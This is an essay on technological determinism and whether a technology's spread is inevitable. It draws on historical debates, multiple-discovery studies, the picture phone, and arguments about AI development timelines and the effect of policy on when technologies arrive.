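# Technological determinism and the inference that a technology's spread is inevitable

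## What technological determinism claims

Technological determinism is a family of claims about what drives technology and how it affects people. Some determinists hold that technology develops by a logic of its own, some that useful inventions spread whatever anyone chooses, and some that the tools a society uses determine its form. Economists, historians and philosophers have argued over these ideas since the nineteenth century. In everyday argument, people mostly use them without the name. They say that nobody can stop a new technology because nobody managed to stop the earlier ones, and conclude that there is no point in opposing it.

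Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, gave a very short version of the claim in 2019. "Technology happens because it is possible," he told the New York Times, paraphrasing J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The Times published the exchange in 2023, and Fox Business (2023) reported it in *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare*. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a philanthropic programme on nuclear weapons, disagrees with this remark in an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*. He points out that only nine countries have the bomb, and concludes that being possible does not make a technology inevitable.

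Oppenheimer claimed less than Altman does. Altman probably had in mind his sentence, reproduced by Today in Science History, that the deep things in science "are found because it was possible to find them". That remark is about discovery, and it leaves open how many countries will build a weapon from what scientists find. Oppenheimer came closer to Altman's claim in a November 1945 speech to the Los Alamos scientists, which the Nuclear Museum has online: "If you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing." But he was explaining why scientists had done the work. Within months he was helping to draft an American plan for international control of atomic energy, which suggests he thought the spread of the bomb could be controlled.

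### Three claims that share the name

The term "technological determinism" covers three claims, which makes it easy to move from a claim about discovery to one about spread without noticing. The first, about *order*, is that inventions arrive in a roughly fixed sequence because each needs others before it. The second, about *spread*, is that once an invention exists and benefits those who adopt it, more states, firms or people will adopt it, whatever anyone decides. The third, about *social outcomes*, is that a society's technology determines what kind of society it is, including who works for whom and perhaps who rules.

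Accepting one of these claims does not commit anyone to the others. The claim about order rules out electric light before electricity, but it allows for a society that has electricity and never adopts electric light. Inferring that a technology will arrive requires a further premise about what people will want and what will happen to them if they go without it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) base this premise on economic incentives and conclude that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order regardless of what it chooses now.

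Critics of technological determinism often define it without mentioning the spread of technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on AI and existential risk, describes the strong form as the view that technological development follows its own internal logic and dictates social change. That definition covers the order in which inventions appear and their effects on society, but not how widely they spread. *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a paper on information retrieval (the field behind search engines), defines determinism in much the same way, but its example is the belief that an AI-shaped future is inevitable. That belief is largely about spread, since someone could hold it while thinking that inventions come in no particular order and that societies can use AI in many different ways.

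People oppose technologies because of the effects they expect on society, but whether opposition is pointless depends on the claims about the order in which technologies arrive and how they spread, so the claim about social outcomes can be set aside for now.

### From Marx to the critics

In *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), Merritt Roe Smith dates the modern debate from Karl Marx's claim in the 1840s that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Writers usually credit the phrase "technological determinism" to the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who argued in the early twentieth century that daily work with machines changes people's habits of thought. In 1914 Veblen reversed a proverb by calling invention the mother of necessity. By 1921 the economist Alvin Hansen was criticising the technological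 reading of history in a journal article.

Robert Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) revived the debate by splitting Marx's line into the questions of whether technology follows a fixed path and how a given technology shapes social relations.

The economist Heilbroner argued that technology develops along a fixed path. The steam-mill follows the hand-mill, he wrote, because technical progress has "one and only one grand avenue of advance", and no society can reach hydroelectric power before it has mastered steam. He gave three pieces of evidence. First, different people often make the same invention at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a definite frontier of knowledge. Second, technology makes few leaps. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power from the atom in 1700. Third, technical progress has always seemed predictable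 in outline, and he suggested that many scientists would be willing to sketch the technology of 25 or even 50 years ahead. This last point is weak because scientists' willingness to forecast doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate, and Heilbroner himself refers readers in a footnote to a catalogue of "chastening mistakes".

Heilbroner's explanation for the sequence is better than his evidence for it. An age can build only what its knowledge and material skill allow. Hero of Alexandria had a kind of steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy. Producing steam power economically required large, reasonably accurate iron cylinders, and even in the eighteenth century James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble getting the piston to fit. Other industries must also be able to adapt, which takes specialised firms and a slow accumulation of capital. These requirements give good reason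 to think that some technologies must come before others. Heilbroner claimed only that his case was plausible enough to deserve empirical study.

Heilbroner was more guarded about social outcomes. A steam-mill needs workers who come to one place on a strict timetable and people to supervise them, so the machine does constrain how people work. But the Soviet Union had a technical base much like that of old-fashioned capitalism and called itself socialist. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial *manager*. Heilbroner also passed on a warning about engineers who credit the typewriter with bringing women into offices, when Japan had women office workers who hardly used typewriters. He settled on "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James.

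Heilbroner gives much less support to the claim about spread than to the claim about order. His fixed sequence holds only for societies "interested in originating and applying" such technology, and he thought that the rewards a society offers partly decide where its technology advances. Interchangeable parts appeared in France, then independently in England, but took root in neither country for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in the United States, which had government support, expensive labour and no guild traditions. Labour-saving machines, likewise, are rarely adopted where labour is cheap. So a reader can accept everything Heilbroner says about order and still think that adoption depends on wages, markets and policy. A determinist can reply that Britain and France did eventually adopt interchangeable parts, so the example shows only delay.

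Heilbroner concluded that determinism is a problem of one period in history, in which markets and science drive technical change while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". In such a period, technology feels like an outside force. He expected this to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967, so for him the autonomy of technology depended partly on institutions, which can change.

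The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three uses of the term "technological determinism" by how each explains technology's power over society. On the *nomological* (law-like) account, the laws of nature and the present state of technology leave society only one possible future. On the *normative* account, people lose control of technology because they have come to judge it only by efficiency and profit. On the *unintended consequences* account, even careful people cannot foresee or control what their inventions will do. Bimber thought that only the nomological account deserved the name. The normative account attributes the cause to human attitudes, and people can fail to foresee a result that technology did not make inevitable.

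Taylor Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, doubts that many nomological determinists exist outside the popular media. He classes Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner, theorists of runaway technology, as normative determinists, for whom technology drives history because societies leave innovators, businesses and markets to sort good inventions from bad. Dotson adds that the belief that technology follows its own course reinforces itself. Citizens who hold it see the government's job as helping them adapt, so nobody steers the technology, and it does then follow its own course. His main example is American farming, where talk of "agribusiness" as the next natural stage helped justify the government policies that produced it. If he is right, some past technologies met little resistance because people already believed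 that resistance was hopeless.

Social constructivists criticised determinism on different grounds. In the 1980s the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker studied how the bicycle got its shape. Young men liked the fast, dangerous high-wheeler, other riders wanted something they would not fall off, and the modern low-wheeled bicycle came out of that contest among users and makers. *Critical Constructivism*, an essay defending this tradition, credits Pinch and Bijker with freeing the study of technology from the idea that it must "follow a unique track", since alternative designs always exist. The argument is convincing about design, but it weakens the claim about spread less, because some kind of bicycle ended up nearly everywhere.

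In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe observed that critics use the term "technological determinism" far more than adherents do, typically to dismiss a theory. Dotson makes a similar complaint. Dafoe thought determinist claims deserved more serious consideration and proposed a mechanism for them, military-economic adaptationism, in which military and economic competition rewards the societies that adopt powerful technologies.

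Few people call themselves determinists, but many reason like one. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) contrasts academic specialists, who mostly favour social shaping, with the politicians and computer scientists who talk about AI as a force acting on society from outside. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls humanity's passage through powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently suggested that AI's development is unavoidable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal said of the pause in AI development that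 some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen."

### The argument from past technologies

Remarks like these lean on an argument that people seldom spell out. It has five steps.

1. Earlier technologies that rewarded their adopters spread despite resistance.
2. This technology rewards its adopters.
3. It resembles the earlier ones in what matters.
4. So it will spread.
5. So opposition cannot change the outcome.

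This is a better argument than Altman's claim that "technology happens because it is possible." Taken literally, that claim implies that every possible technology gets built, and Dotson notes that the many promising inventions that failed are enough to refute it. The five steps avoid this objection because they concern only technologies that reward their adopters, but they risk being circular. If the only sign that a technology "rewarded its adopters" is that it spread, step 1 is true by definition and nobody can check step 2 until the technology has spread or failed to. The argument needs a measure of reward that people can apply beforehand, such as profit or military advantage.

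Step 1 is a claim about history. If it covers most such technologies rather than all of them, step 4 has to read "will probably spread". Step 2 is about the new technology, and it doesn't specify who gets the reward, though a machine can enrich one firm and leave the country that hosts it worse off. The argument depends most on step 3, which usually gets the least defence. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) argue that the prominent disputes about AI are largely disagreements about the history and future of technological change, with technical facts playing a smaller part. That is roughly what one would expect if people were disagreeing about steps 1 and 3 without saying so.

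Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone. A technology can spread and still arrive later, reach fewer people or come with different safeguards because somebody fought it. Blumenthal doubted that a pause would happen, which is a prediction about one measure and falls short of step 5. Michael Rothschild, whom the study of the hearings quotes, does take the full step. He argued that capitalism is inevitable and thought it "a waste of time and mental energy" to take sides over something that nature brings about. His argument applies to a technology only if, as with the weather, nothing people do makes any difference to it, and steps 1 to 4 do not establish this.

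The argument can fail at any step and its conclusion can still be true. A technology might spread because a government subsidises it or a company gives it away, even if the historical parallels are worthless. Refuting step 3 therefore removes a reason to believe that the technology will spread, but it doesn't show that people could stop it. *Sussex academics challenge tech-driven futures in a UNESCO think-piece* (University of Sussex, 2026) summarises Adrian Smith and Andy Stirling's argument that the appearance of determinism is convenient for the interests that hold power over technological choices. That may well be so, but a belief can be convenient for those interests and still be correct.

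## What it means to call a technology inevitable

People who call a technology's spread inevitable rarely explain what they mean. On one useful definition, an outcome is inevitable relative to a range of possible actions if it happens whichever of them people take. For example, if a dam is about to burst above a town, the flood is inevitable relative to what the mayor can do that afternoon, but it was not inevitable relative to what the dam's inspectors could have done ten years earlier.

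The range of choices considered matters because an outcome can be beyond one person's control but within a group's. An engineer who resigns from a weapons laboratory probably makes no difference to whether the weapon gets built, but the governments that fund all such laboratories could together stop it. Someone who concludes from "my choice changes nothing" that "nobody's choices change anything" has moved from considering one person's choices to considering everyone's.

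Inevitability also differs from high probability. Suppose a technology will arrive unless governments ban it, a ban would certainly work, and governments have a 5% chance of agreeing on one. A forecaster should then put the chance of arrival at 95%, but the technology isn't inevitable, because a ban would stop it. Senator Blumenthal's doubt about a pause in AI development was a forecast of this sort, about what people would choose.

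### Sensitivity to small differences

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem gave historians a similar definition in *Historical contingency* (1997). She calls an outcome contingent to the extent that it is sensitive to initial conditions, and necessary to the extent that it is not, so necessity comes in degrees. Her definition also separates necessity from causation, since contingent events have causes just as necessary ones do. It allows human action to make a difference without first requiring an answer to whether people have free will.

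Calling an event inevitable is different from accepting strict determinism, the view that each state of the world allows only one later state. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, points out that even if the world is deterministic, historians never know its exact state. For example, the fact that someone tried to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914 is consistent with his survival as well as his death. The First World War was inevitable if Europe would have gone to war in nearly all the histories that fit the known facts, but not if it would have stayed at peace in many of those where he lived. A determinist could accept either answer. Likewise, someone can believe that every event in the history of a technology had a cause and still think that its spread depended on a few decisions.

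Harley (2014), in *History lessons*, names the two pictures. On the "inertial" view, the past has momentum and small events rarely change its course, so another crisis would soon have started the war. On the "chaotic" view, small accidents lead to entirely different futures. Harley thinks the right view depends on the situation. If so, a general opinion about history won't settle whether a given technology was bound to spread.

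An outcome is also less inevitable the more specifically people describe it. In a master's thesis on historical necessity, Bakaiev compares a war between the European powers early in the twentieth century with a war that starts on 28 July 1914. Nationalism, imperial rivalry and the conflict in the Balkans could have produced the first in many ways, but far fewer chains of events lead to a war starting on that exact date.

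### The debate about science

Philosophers of science have debated a similar question, and Kinzel's *State of the field* surveys that debate. Around 2000, Ian Hacking asked whether, if the results of a scientific investigation are correct, any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would contain or imply the same results. "Inevitabilists" answer yes, while "contingentists" think that an equally successful science could have reached different results. Léna Soler argued that the dispute ultimately depends on whether different paths of research eventually converge, and on how long that takes. The time matters a great deal for technology, because the fact that two societies would end up with the same machines after 300 years is little help in predicting what either will have in ten.

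Inevitabilists usually attach conditions to their claim. Hacking's typical inevitabilist is the physicist Steven Weinberg, who believed that physics would arrive at the same final theory whatever its cultural starting point. But he accepted that a collapse of public support and funding could end research in particle physics. Kinzel calls this kind of claim "conditional inevitability".

A claim of inevitability becomes empty if enough conditions are attached to it. Hacking's example is the speed of light, which is about 186,000 miles per second. In the seventeenth century, Ole Römer's serious and laborious work led to a figure of about 140,000. An inevitabilist can reply that Römer would have found the modern value if he had used modern instruments and made no mistakes, but that claim is close to a tautology. So is the claim that a technology will arrive in any society that wants it, can afford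 it and keeps working on it. Opponents of a technology are usually trying to change those conditions.

Contingentists have a matching problem, which Hacking called "put up or shut up". Critics ask them to produce the alternative science, and they can't, because that would take a whole scientific community working for decades. Kinzel concludes that no amount of historical evidence would force either side to concede. The evidence is somewhat better for technology, because countries sometimes make different decisions about the same machine at the same time. But countries also copy and threaten one another, so their decisions are not independent trials.

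Even if scientific results were inevitable, that would support only part of the case that technology is. Hacking restricted his question to theories and experimental findings and left out technological applications. If the speed of light has one value, competent investigators will tend to converge on it. Nature also determines whether a machine works, but the machine needs people who will pay for it and authorities who will allow it. Someone can therefore consistently believe that the results of physics were inevitable and that power stations were not.

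Hacking rated himself a 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly inevitabilist) to 5 (strongly contingentist). The philosopher Joseph Martin doubts that one scale can represent all the positions. In *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?* (2013), he argues that claims of contingency differ in which elements of science they concern and in what those elements depend on. A technology also has such elements, including its invention, when it is invented, the form it takes, how many people adopt it and how they use it.

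### The picture phone

The picture phone shows that an invention can exist without soon coming into common use. Kevin Kelly, who helped launch *Wired* magazine, saw a working one at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and expected to have one at home any day. In *Technological Inevitability*, he distinguishes two senses in which an invention may be inevitable. The first is that somebody will sooner or later build it, which he thinks is trivially true of nearly anything that can be built. The second is that it will come into common use whatever billions of people would prefer.

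The case for inevitability is good when applied to invention. An artist sketched a picture phone in 1878, two years after the patent on the telephone. The German post office demonstrated working prototypes in 1938, and AT&T, the American telephone company, had its own by 1964. These people worked in different decades and under different economic systems, which is roughly the variation needed to test whether an invention depends on its circumstances. The test isn't clean, because the later builders could have known about the earlier attempts.

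A technology can eventually spread but do so much later than predicted. When AT&T launched an improved Picturephone, the Mod II, in 1970, it expected "perhaps one million sets in use" by 1980, as NYU's *The Picturephone Mod II* quotes. According to Kelly, the Picturephone never had more than about 500 paying subscribers, and AT&T cancelled it. Someone who called the picture phone inevitable in 1970 was right that people would one day make video calls, but if they shared AT&T's expectation for 1980, they were wrong by a factor of hundreds at least.

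The form and uses changed as well. AT&T charged a fee for a special telephone with a screen, which ran on its own network. When Kelly finally made the kind of call he had imagined as a child, he reached his daughter in Shanghai using free software on an ordinary computer. By 1971 Alcoa had found a way to look up stored company data on its Picturephones. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* observes that people now do such things, but mostly without live video, and that face-to-face calling, the product's main purpose, "commands only a modest market".

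That verdict on scale is now out of date. Kelly, writing about 45 years after the fair, also noted that video calling had not become common even though it was free. By 2020 Carnegie Mellon described FaceTime, Skype and Zoom as easily accessible, whereas video calls had once been for the elite. Kelly had allowed for something like this, suggesting that the picture phone might be "more inevitable over a 50-year span". He thought its history supported both the view that it had to happen and the view that it did not. These views can both be true if the first is about invention and the second is about widespread use by a certain date. Somebody was very likely to build a picture phone, but a mass market by 1980 needed cheaper technology and more interest than AT&T found.

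Kelly believes in technological inevitability but concedes that the details are open. He told Smithsonian magazine, in *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*, that telephones were inevitable but the iPhone was not. In The Technium's *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, he argues that electrification in some form was unavoidable, while the type of current, the voltage, and whether the business ran for profit were open. He has less evidence that electrification was unavoidable than that its details were open, since, as he admits, we have seen civilisation develop only once. Even if he is right about both, opponents of a technology still have much to contest, because they often object to who owns it or how widely firms use it.

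### Will everything possible be built?

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives a careful version of the claim that technologies arrive eventually, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. He proposes that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a very large but finite box. Where you pour determines which piles grow first, but if you keep pouring, the sand eventually fills the box. Similarly, funding can bring some capabilities sooner, but the neglected ones still arrive, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made them so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

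Bostrom stresses that this is not a tautology and describes two ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort ever reaches it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. Opponents of a particular technology hope for the second outcome. Bostrom doubts they will get it because the effort needed keeps shrinking, so a refusal has to hold against more and more people who could break it. That is a serious difficulty for any permanent ban, provided that someone still wants the technology and enforcement doesn't improve at the same rate.

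The conjecture also applies only if development efforts continue. Human extinction would end them, and so might a very stable government with great powers of surveillance that prefers to keep things as they are, which is one of the futures Bostrom considers. The conjecture covers only whether humanity obtains a capability. Bostrom says that people may obtain one without using it in a particular way, or at all, and that the results may depend on laws, institutions, individual choices, chance and the order in which technologies arrive. The conjecture alone therefore does not show that a technology will spread.

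In *Which Future?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2026) in effect replies to Bostrom. He grants that early technologies may have been nearly inevitable, but thinks this is almost certainly untrue of more advanced ones, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially. "Almost all possible technologies will never be invented," he writes, however long and hard people look. For example, a device whose design involves 100 yes-or-no decisions has 2<sup>100</sup> possible versions, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Checking a billion of them every second would take around 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe, so people would never fill Bostrom's box even if it is finite.

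Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities, and many designs can provide the same one, so Nielsen can be right about designs without refuting it. People can fly even though they will never build most of the possible aircraft. The conjecture is doubtful only if some important capability depends on a few designs hidden among a vast number of useless ones, with nothing to guide the search. That could happen with advanced technologies, though inventors don't search at random. Nielsen's argument is also weakest for the technologies that worry him most, "recipes for ruin" that are simple, cheap and able to end civilisation. A simple recipe has few parts, so the number of combinations is small and somebody is much more likely to find it.

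His argument is stronger against the idea that people have no say in which version of a technology they get. If only a tiny fraction of possible designs will ever exist, then what people fund, forbid and reward helps determine which ones do, and some designs may be far safer than others.

### Eventually, and within ten years

A technology that is bound to come eventually may not be bound to come soon. In *On Inevitability* (2026), Borretti objects that "inevitable" covers the entire future of humanity, over which almost anything will happen. Human extinction is inevitable in that sense, if only because of thermodynamics. This broad meaning lets people argue that because superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, will exist one day, we may as well build it now. Borretti compares this to reasoning that because I will die someday, I might as well die today.

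He suggests replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable then has to say whether it is 10-inevitable or 1,000-inevitable, and people can argue about the answer. A usable definition also accounts for the choices people could make. A technology is inevitable within n years if its chance of arriving by then stays close to 100% whatever people might realistically do.

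Borretti denies that superintelligence is inevitable within ten years. He says that the frontier consists in effect of two companies in the same city, which spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly and have little political power to resist regulation. The count of two is arguable, since Google and several Chinese firms also train leading models. But his general point is sound, because an outcome that depends on a few very expensive projects is sensitive to what a few governments and firms decide. The industry's concentration doesn't settle whether they could realistically decide to stop.

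A numerical example shows the difference between "eventually" and "within ten years". Suppose a technology that does not yet exist has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it fails to arrive for ten years running is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so the chance that it arrives within ten years is 65%. Within a hundred years its arrival is almost certain. If a policy halves the yearly chance to 5%, the probability of arrival within ten years drops to 40%, but within a hundred years it is still 99%. The last column of the table is for a policy under which the yearly chance starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its value every year, to 9%, 8.1% and so on.

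| Arrival within | Chance stays at 10% a year | Chance stays at 5% a year | Chance starts at 10% and keeps falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 65% | 40% | 49% |
| 25 years | 93% | 72% | 62% |
| 50 years | 99% | 92% | 64% |
| 100 years | over 99.9% | 99% | 64% |

The policy doubles the average wait from 10 years to 20, and after 13 years the technology is 26 percentage points less likely to exist than it would have been. Someone who looks only at the bottom row of the first two columns will miss this and conclude that the policy is pointless. Even a temporary policy causes a delay. If the yearly chance falls to 5% for a decade and then returns to 10%, the technology is from then on as likely to exist as it would have been about five years earlier without the policy.

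The last column shows that eventual arrival is not guaranteed either. In discussing whether civilisation could stay in one condition for ever, Bostrom points out that if there is some chance of change in every period, change is certain in the end unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough. Here it shrinks fast enough that the technology has a 36% probability of never arriving.

These numbers are invented, and a real yearly chance is unlikely to follow any of the three patterns. Without a deliberate effort to limit it, the chance would often rise as components get cheaper and knowledge accumulates, as happened between AT&T's Picturephone and Skype. A policy that halves a rising chance still delays the technology, but by fewer years than it would if the chance were constant. To keep the chance falling for decades, people would have to make the technology harder to build, or less attractive,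 faster than general progress makes it easier.

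## The case that technology follows a fixed course

Determinists doubt that anyone can hold back a useful technology for decades while general progress makes it easier to build. Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, hold a strong version of this view. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Banning some technologies and pursuing others puts barriers in the stream, but these only delay the water's arrival at the valley floor. They argue that physics determines what people can build and what they must build first, and that economic incentives push people to build whatever is profitable.

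They allow some exceptions. A society can do without a technology if a substitute works nearly as well, and it can delay one whose benefits would take generations to appear. But they argue that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

Determinists support the view that technology follows a fixed course with evidence that several people often invent the same thing at once, with resemblances between societies that had no contact, and with an argument about competition. Simultaneous invention is the best documented of these, but only the argument about competition is directly about how technologies spread.

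### Multiple discovery

Barnett and colleagues argue that inventions appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, citing cases in which two people invented nearly the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Neither knew of the other's work, so the world would have had the process that year even without Hall. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a preliminary notice for an almost identical design.

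The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) recounts that they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for examples from 1420 to 1901. At least six men claimed to have independently thought of applying electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" The question assumes that somebody has already built the railway and the motor.

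Robert Merton, another sociologist, had found 261 examples of multiple discovery by 1961, and he noted that scholars had been rediscovering the phenomenon itself since the early nineteenth century. He thought that multiples were the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. But in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" under two conditions, when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and when a good number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Opponents of a technology can sometimes affect the second condition, for example by getting its funding cut or making the work disreputable.

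In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy objects that a long list of multiples shows only that two people can have the same idea, not how common multiples are. He reviewed several attempts to measure the rate and tentatively concluded that 2–3% of scientific discoveries are simultaneous and that an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented within a decade. Those rates are far too low to support Merton's claim.

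In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, checked about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 for other people who had independently pursued the same idea. He found some for 105 of the inventions (55%), counting failed efforts and written descriptions that could plausibly have worked. For 72 (38%), more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. These rates are much higher than Clancy's, and Potter suspects this is because important problems attract more inventors. If so, his figures are more relevant, since people seldom argue about whether a trivial invention is inevitable.

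Even so, Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* goes too far in saying that two or more teams invent almost all significant technologies nearly simultaneously. Potter's count may be too high, because independence is hard to establish. Thomas Hancock, for example, seems to have started work on vulcanising rubber only after he got a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Potter tried to exclude copies like this but doubts that he caught them all. The count may also be too low, because people who would have made an invention often give up, or never start, when they hear that someone else has succeeded, and no count of multiples can include them.

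Potter also asked how long the world waits for an invention after it becomes possible. He had Anthropic's AI model Claude estimate when each of 166 inventions first became plausible and when it first became straightforward. Ninety per cent appeared within 50 years of the straightforward date, according to the results reproduced on the blog (Roughly) Daily. All 60 inventions from after 1900 did, three-quarters of them within ten years. The aeroplane is typical. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) explains that powered flight needed an engine with a lot of power for its weight, which makes the late 1880s the earliest feasible date. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. However, 30 inventions came more than a century after the plausible date. Potter calls the dates an AI's best guess and does not vouch for their accuracy, but the pattern is strong enough to hold even if many of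 them are wrong.

Potter's results support the determinist's claim that inventions usually follow soon after their prerequisites exist, and sooner now than they used to. They do not show that people will build every prerequisite. They also cannot show that people eventually build everything they could, because the list includes only inventions that somebody made.

Some of the prerequisites are social. Crawford (2022) points out in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* that an invention needs a market as well as technical feasibility. Potter suggests that the hypodermic needle probably had to wait for a drug worth injecting, such as morphine, and that barbed wire perhaps had to wait until ranchers wanted to enclose very large areas. If an invention depends partly on demand, a change in what people want, or in what the law lets them buy, can change when it arrives.

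Barnett and colleagues' most recent example is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022, about two years after enough computing power for it became available. They take the short delay as evidence that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites. But that computing power came from chips that had developed from ones designed for video games. Someone worried about language models in 2005 would have had little chance of stopping the sale of graphics cards. Opponents have a better chance of stopping a technology when a prerequisite is expensive and has few other uses, because only people who want the technology will pay for it.

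The evidence from multiple discovery also has a limitation that a better count wouldn't remove. Hall and Héroult both had access to nineteenth-century chemistry and electrical generators, and both lived in industrial countries that rewarded inventors. Their coincidence is good evidence that it didn't matter much which person tried, but it doesn't show that a society organised differently would have wanted cheap aluminium or looked for it. To test that, determinists need societies that developed separately.

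### Societies that had no contact

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas and Europe had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish nevertheless had in common, including irrigated farming, street grids around central plazas, money, the number zero, monumental stone buildings, hereditary nobles, tax officials and standing armies. They add that different civilisations also independently developed metalworking, the wheel and writing. They conclude that societies' problems often have only one efficient solution, and compare this to how vertebrates and the octopus family separately evolved eyes that work like a camera.

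If these resemblances are real, they are better evidence for a fixed course than multiple discovery is, because they come close to a second run of history. Kevin Kelly makes this argument in *Progression of the Inevitable*. Proving that technology follows a fixed course would take a rerun of history, and separate continents are among the best substitutes. Evolutionary biologists disagree about how a rerun of evolution would go. Stephen Jay Gould thought a small change to an early event would have sent life down a radically different path, and Clancy asks whether the same is true of technology.

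Determinists have at most a handful of these natural experiments. They can compare the Old World with the Americas, and perhaps with a few other isolated regions. The societies of Europe, Asia and North Africa traded and copied one another for thousands of years, so they don't count as separate trials. The Spanish, for example, had zero because Indian mathematicians developed it and Arab scholars passed it on. Barnett and colleagues also list the similarities but pass quickly over the differences. The Spanish had steel, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of these.

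The history of the wheel is hard to reconcile with the determinist's reply that the Aztecs were following the same course and had not got as far. Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on toys, yet nobody there used them for carts or for making pots. The Maya even had straight, paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but did not take what looks like the obvious next step of building vehicles to run on them.

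The usual explanation for the absence of carts in Mesoamerica is geography, since the region had no large animals to pull them. Luke Drago, who co-founded an AI company, rejects this because people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts, and because the Incas in South America had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs. His reply is only partly convincing. A cart saves much more labour behind an ox than behind a person, and llamas are small, so carts may have offered too little advantage to be worth building. But if the order in which societies take up technologies depends on which animals live nearby, then societies don't all follow the same course. Determinists would have to claim instead that societies with similar surroundings develop similarly, which is more plausible but much weaker.

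Drago also anticipates the reply that Mexico did eventually get wheels and now has plenty of cars. He calls this unfalsifiable, since nobody can ever wait long enough to refute it, and adds that diffusion is not the same as invention. He is right about invention, because the Spanish brought wheeled transport to Mexico, and its arrival is not evidence either way about whether Mesoamericans would have developed it themselves. But the same history supports the determinist on spread, because people used carts and oxen once the two had arrived together.

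Drago's other examples include an ancient Greek machine for tracking the heavens, unmatched in complexity for well over a thousand years, and Roman concrete, which later builders could not reproduce for nearly two millennia. These societies had a technology and lost it. Barnett and colleagues can call that another delay, but a stream flows only one way, so their analogy doesn't account for losing a technology.

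Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has been collecting cases of divergence in a 2026 series of essays. One is Cahokia, a powerful hierarchical society in North America that had no writing, although Barnett and colleagues say separate civilisations kept inventing it. Maas considers whether a determinist could dismiss such cases by arguing that the technologies were frivolous, that local resources and needs explain the differences, or that the unusual paths were dead ends. He thinks each argument is true of some cases, but none accounts for all of them.

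A determinist can also object that these were not really technological civilisations. Maas takes up this objection in *No True Scotland* and finds fault with five ways of deciding what counts as one. If a civilisation must have monuments, roads and a standing army, it is circular to say that all civilisations converge on them. Requiring great art that lasts favours people who built in stone. The Kushans built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar, but lightning repeatedly burned them down. Requiring a society to treat its people well would exclude the inventions of oppressive states, which most early states were. Resilience is also a poor test, since peoples with simpler technology sometimes overran complex states, as the Sea Peoples did at the end of the Bronze Age.

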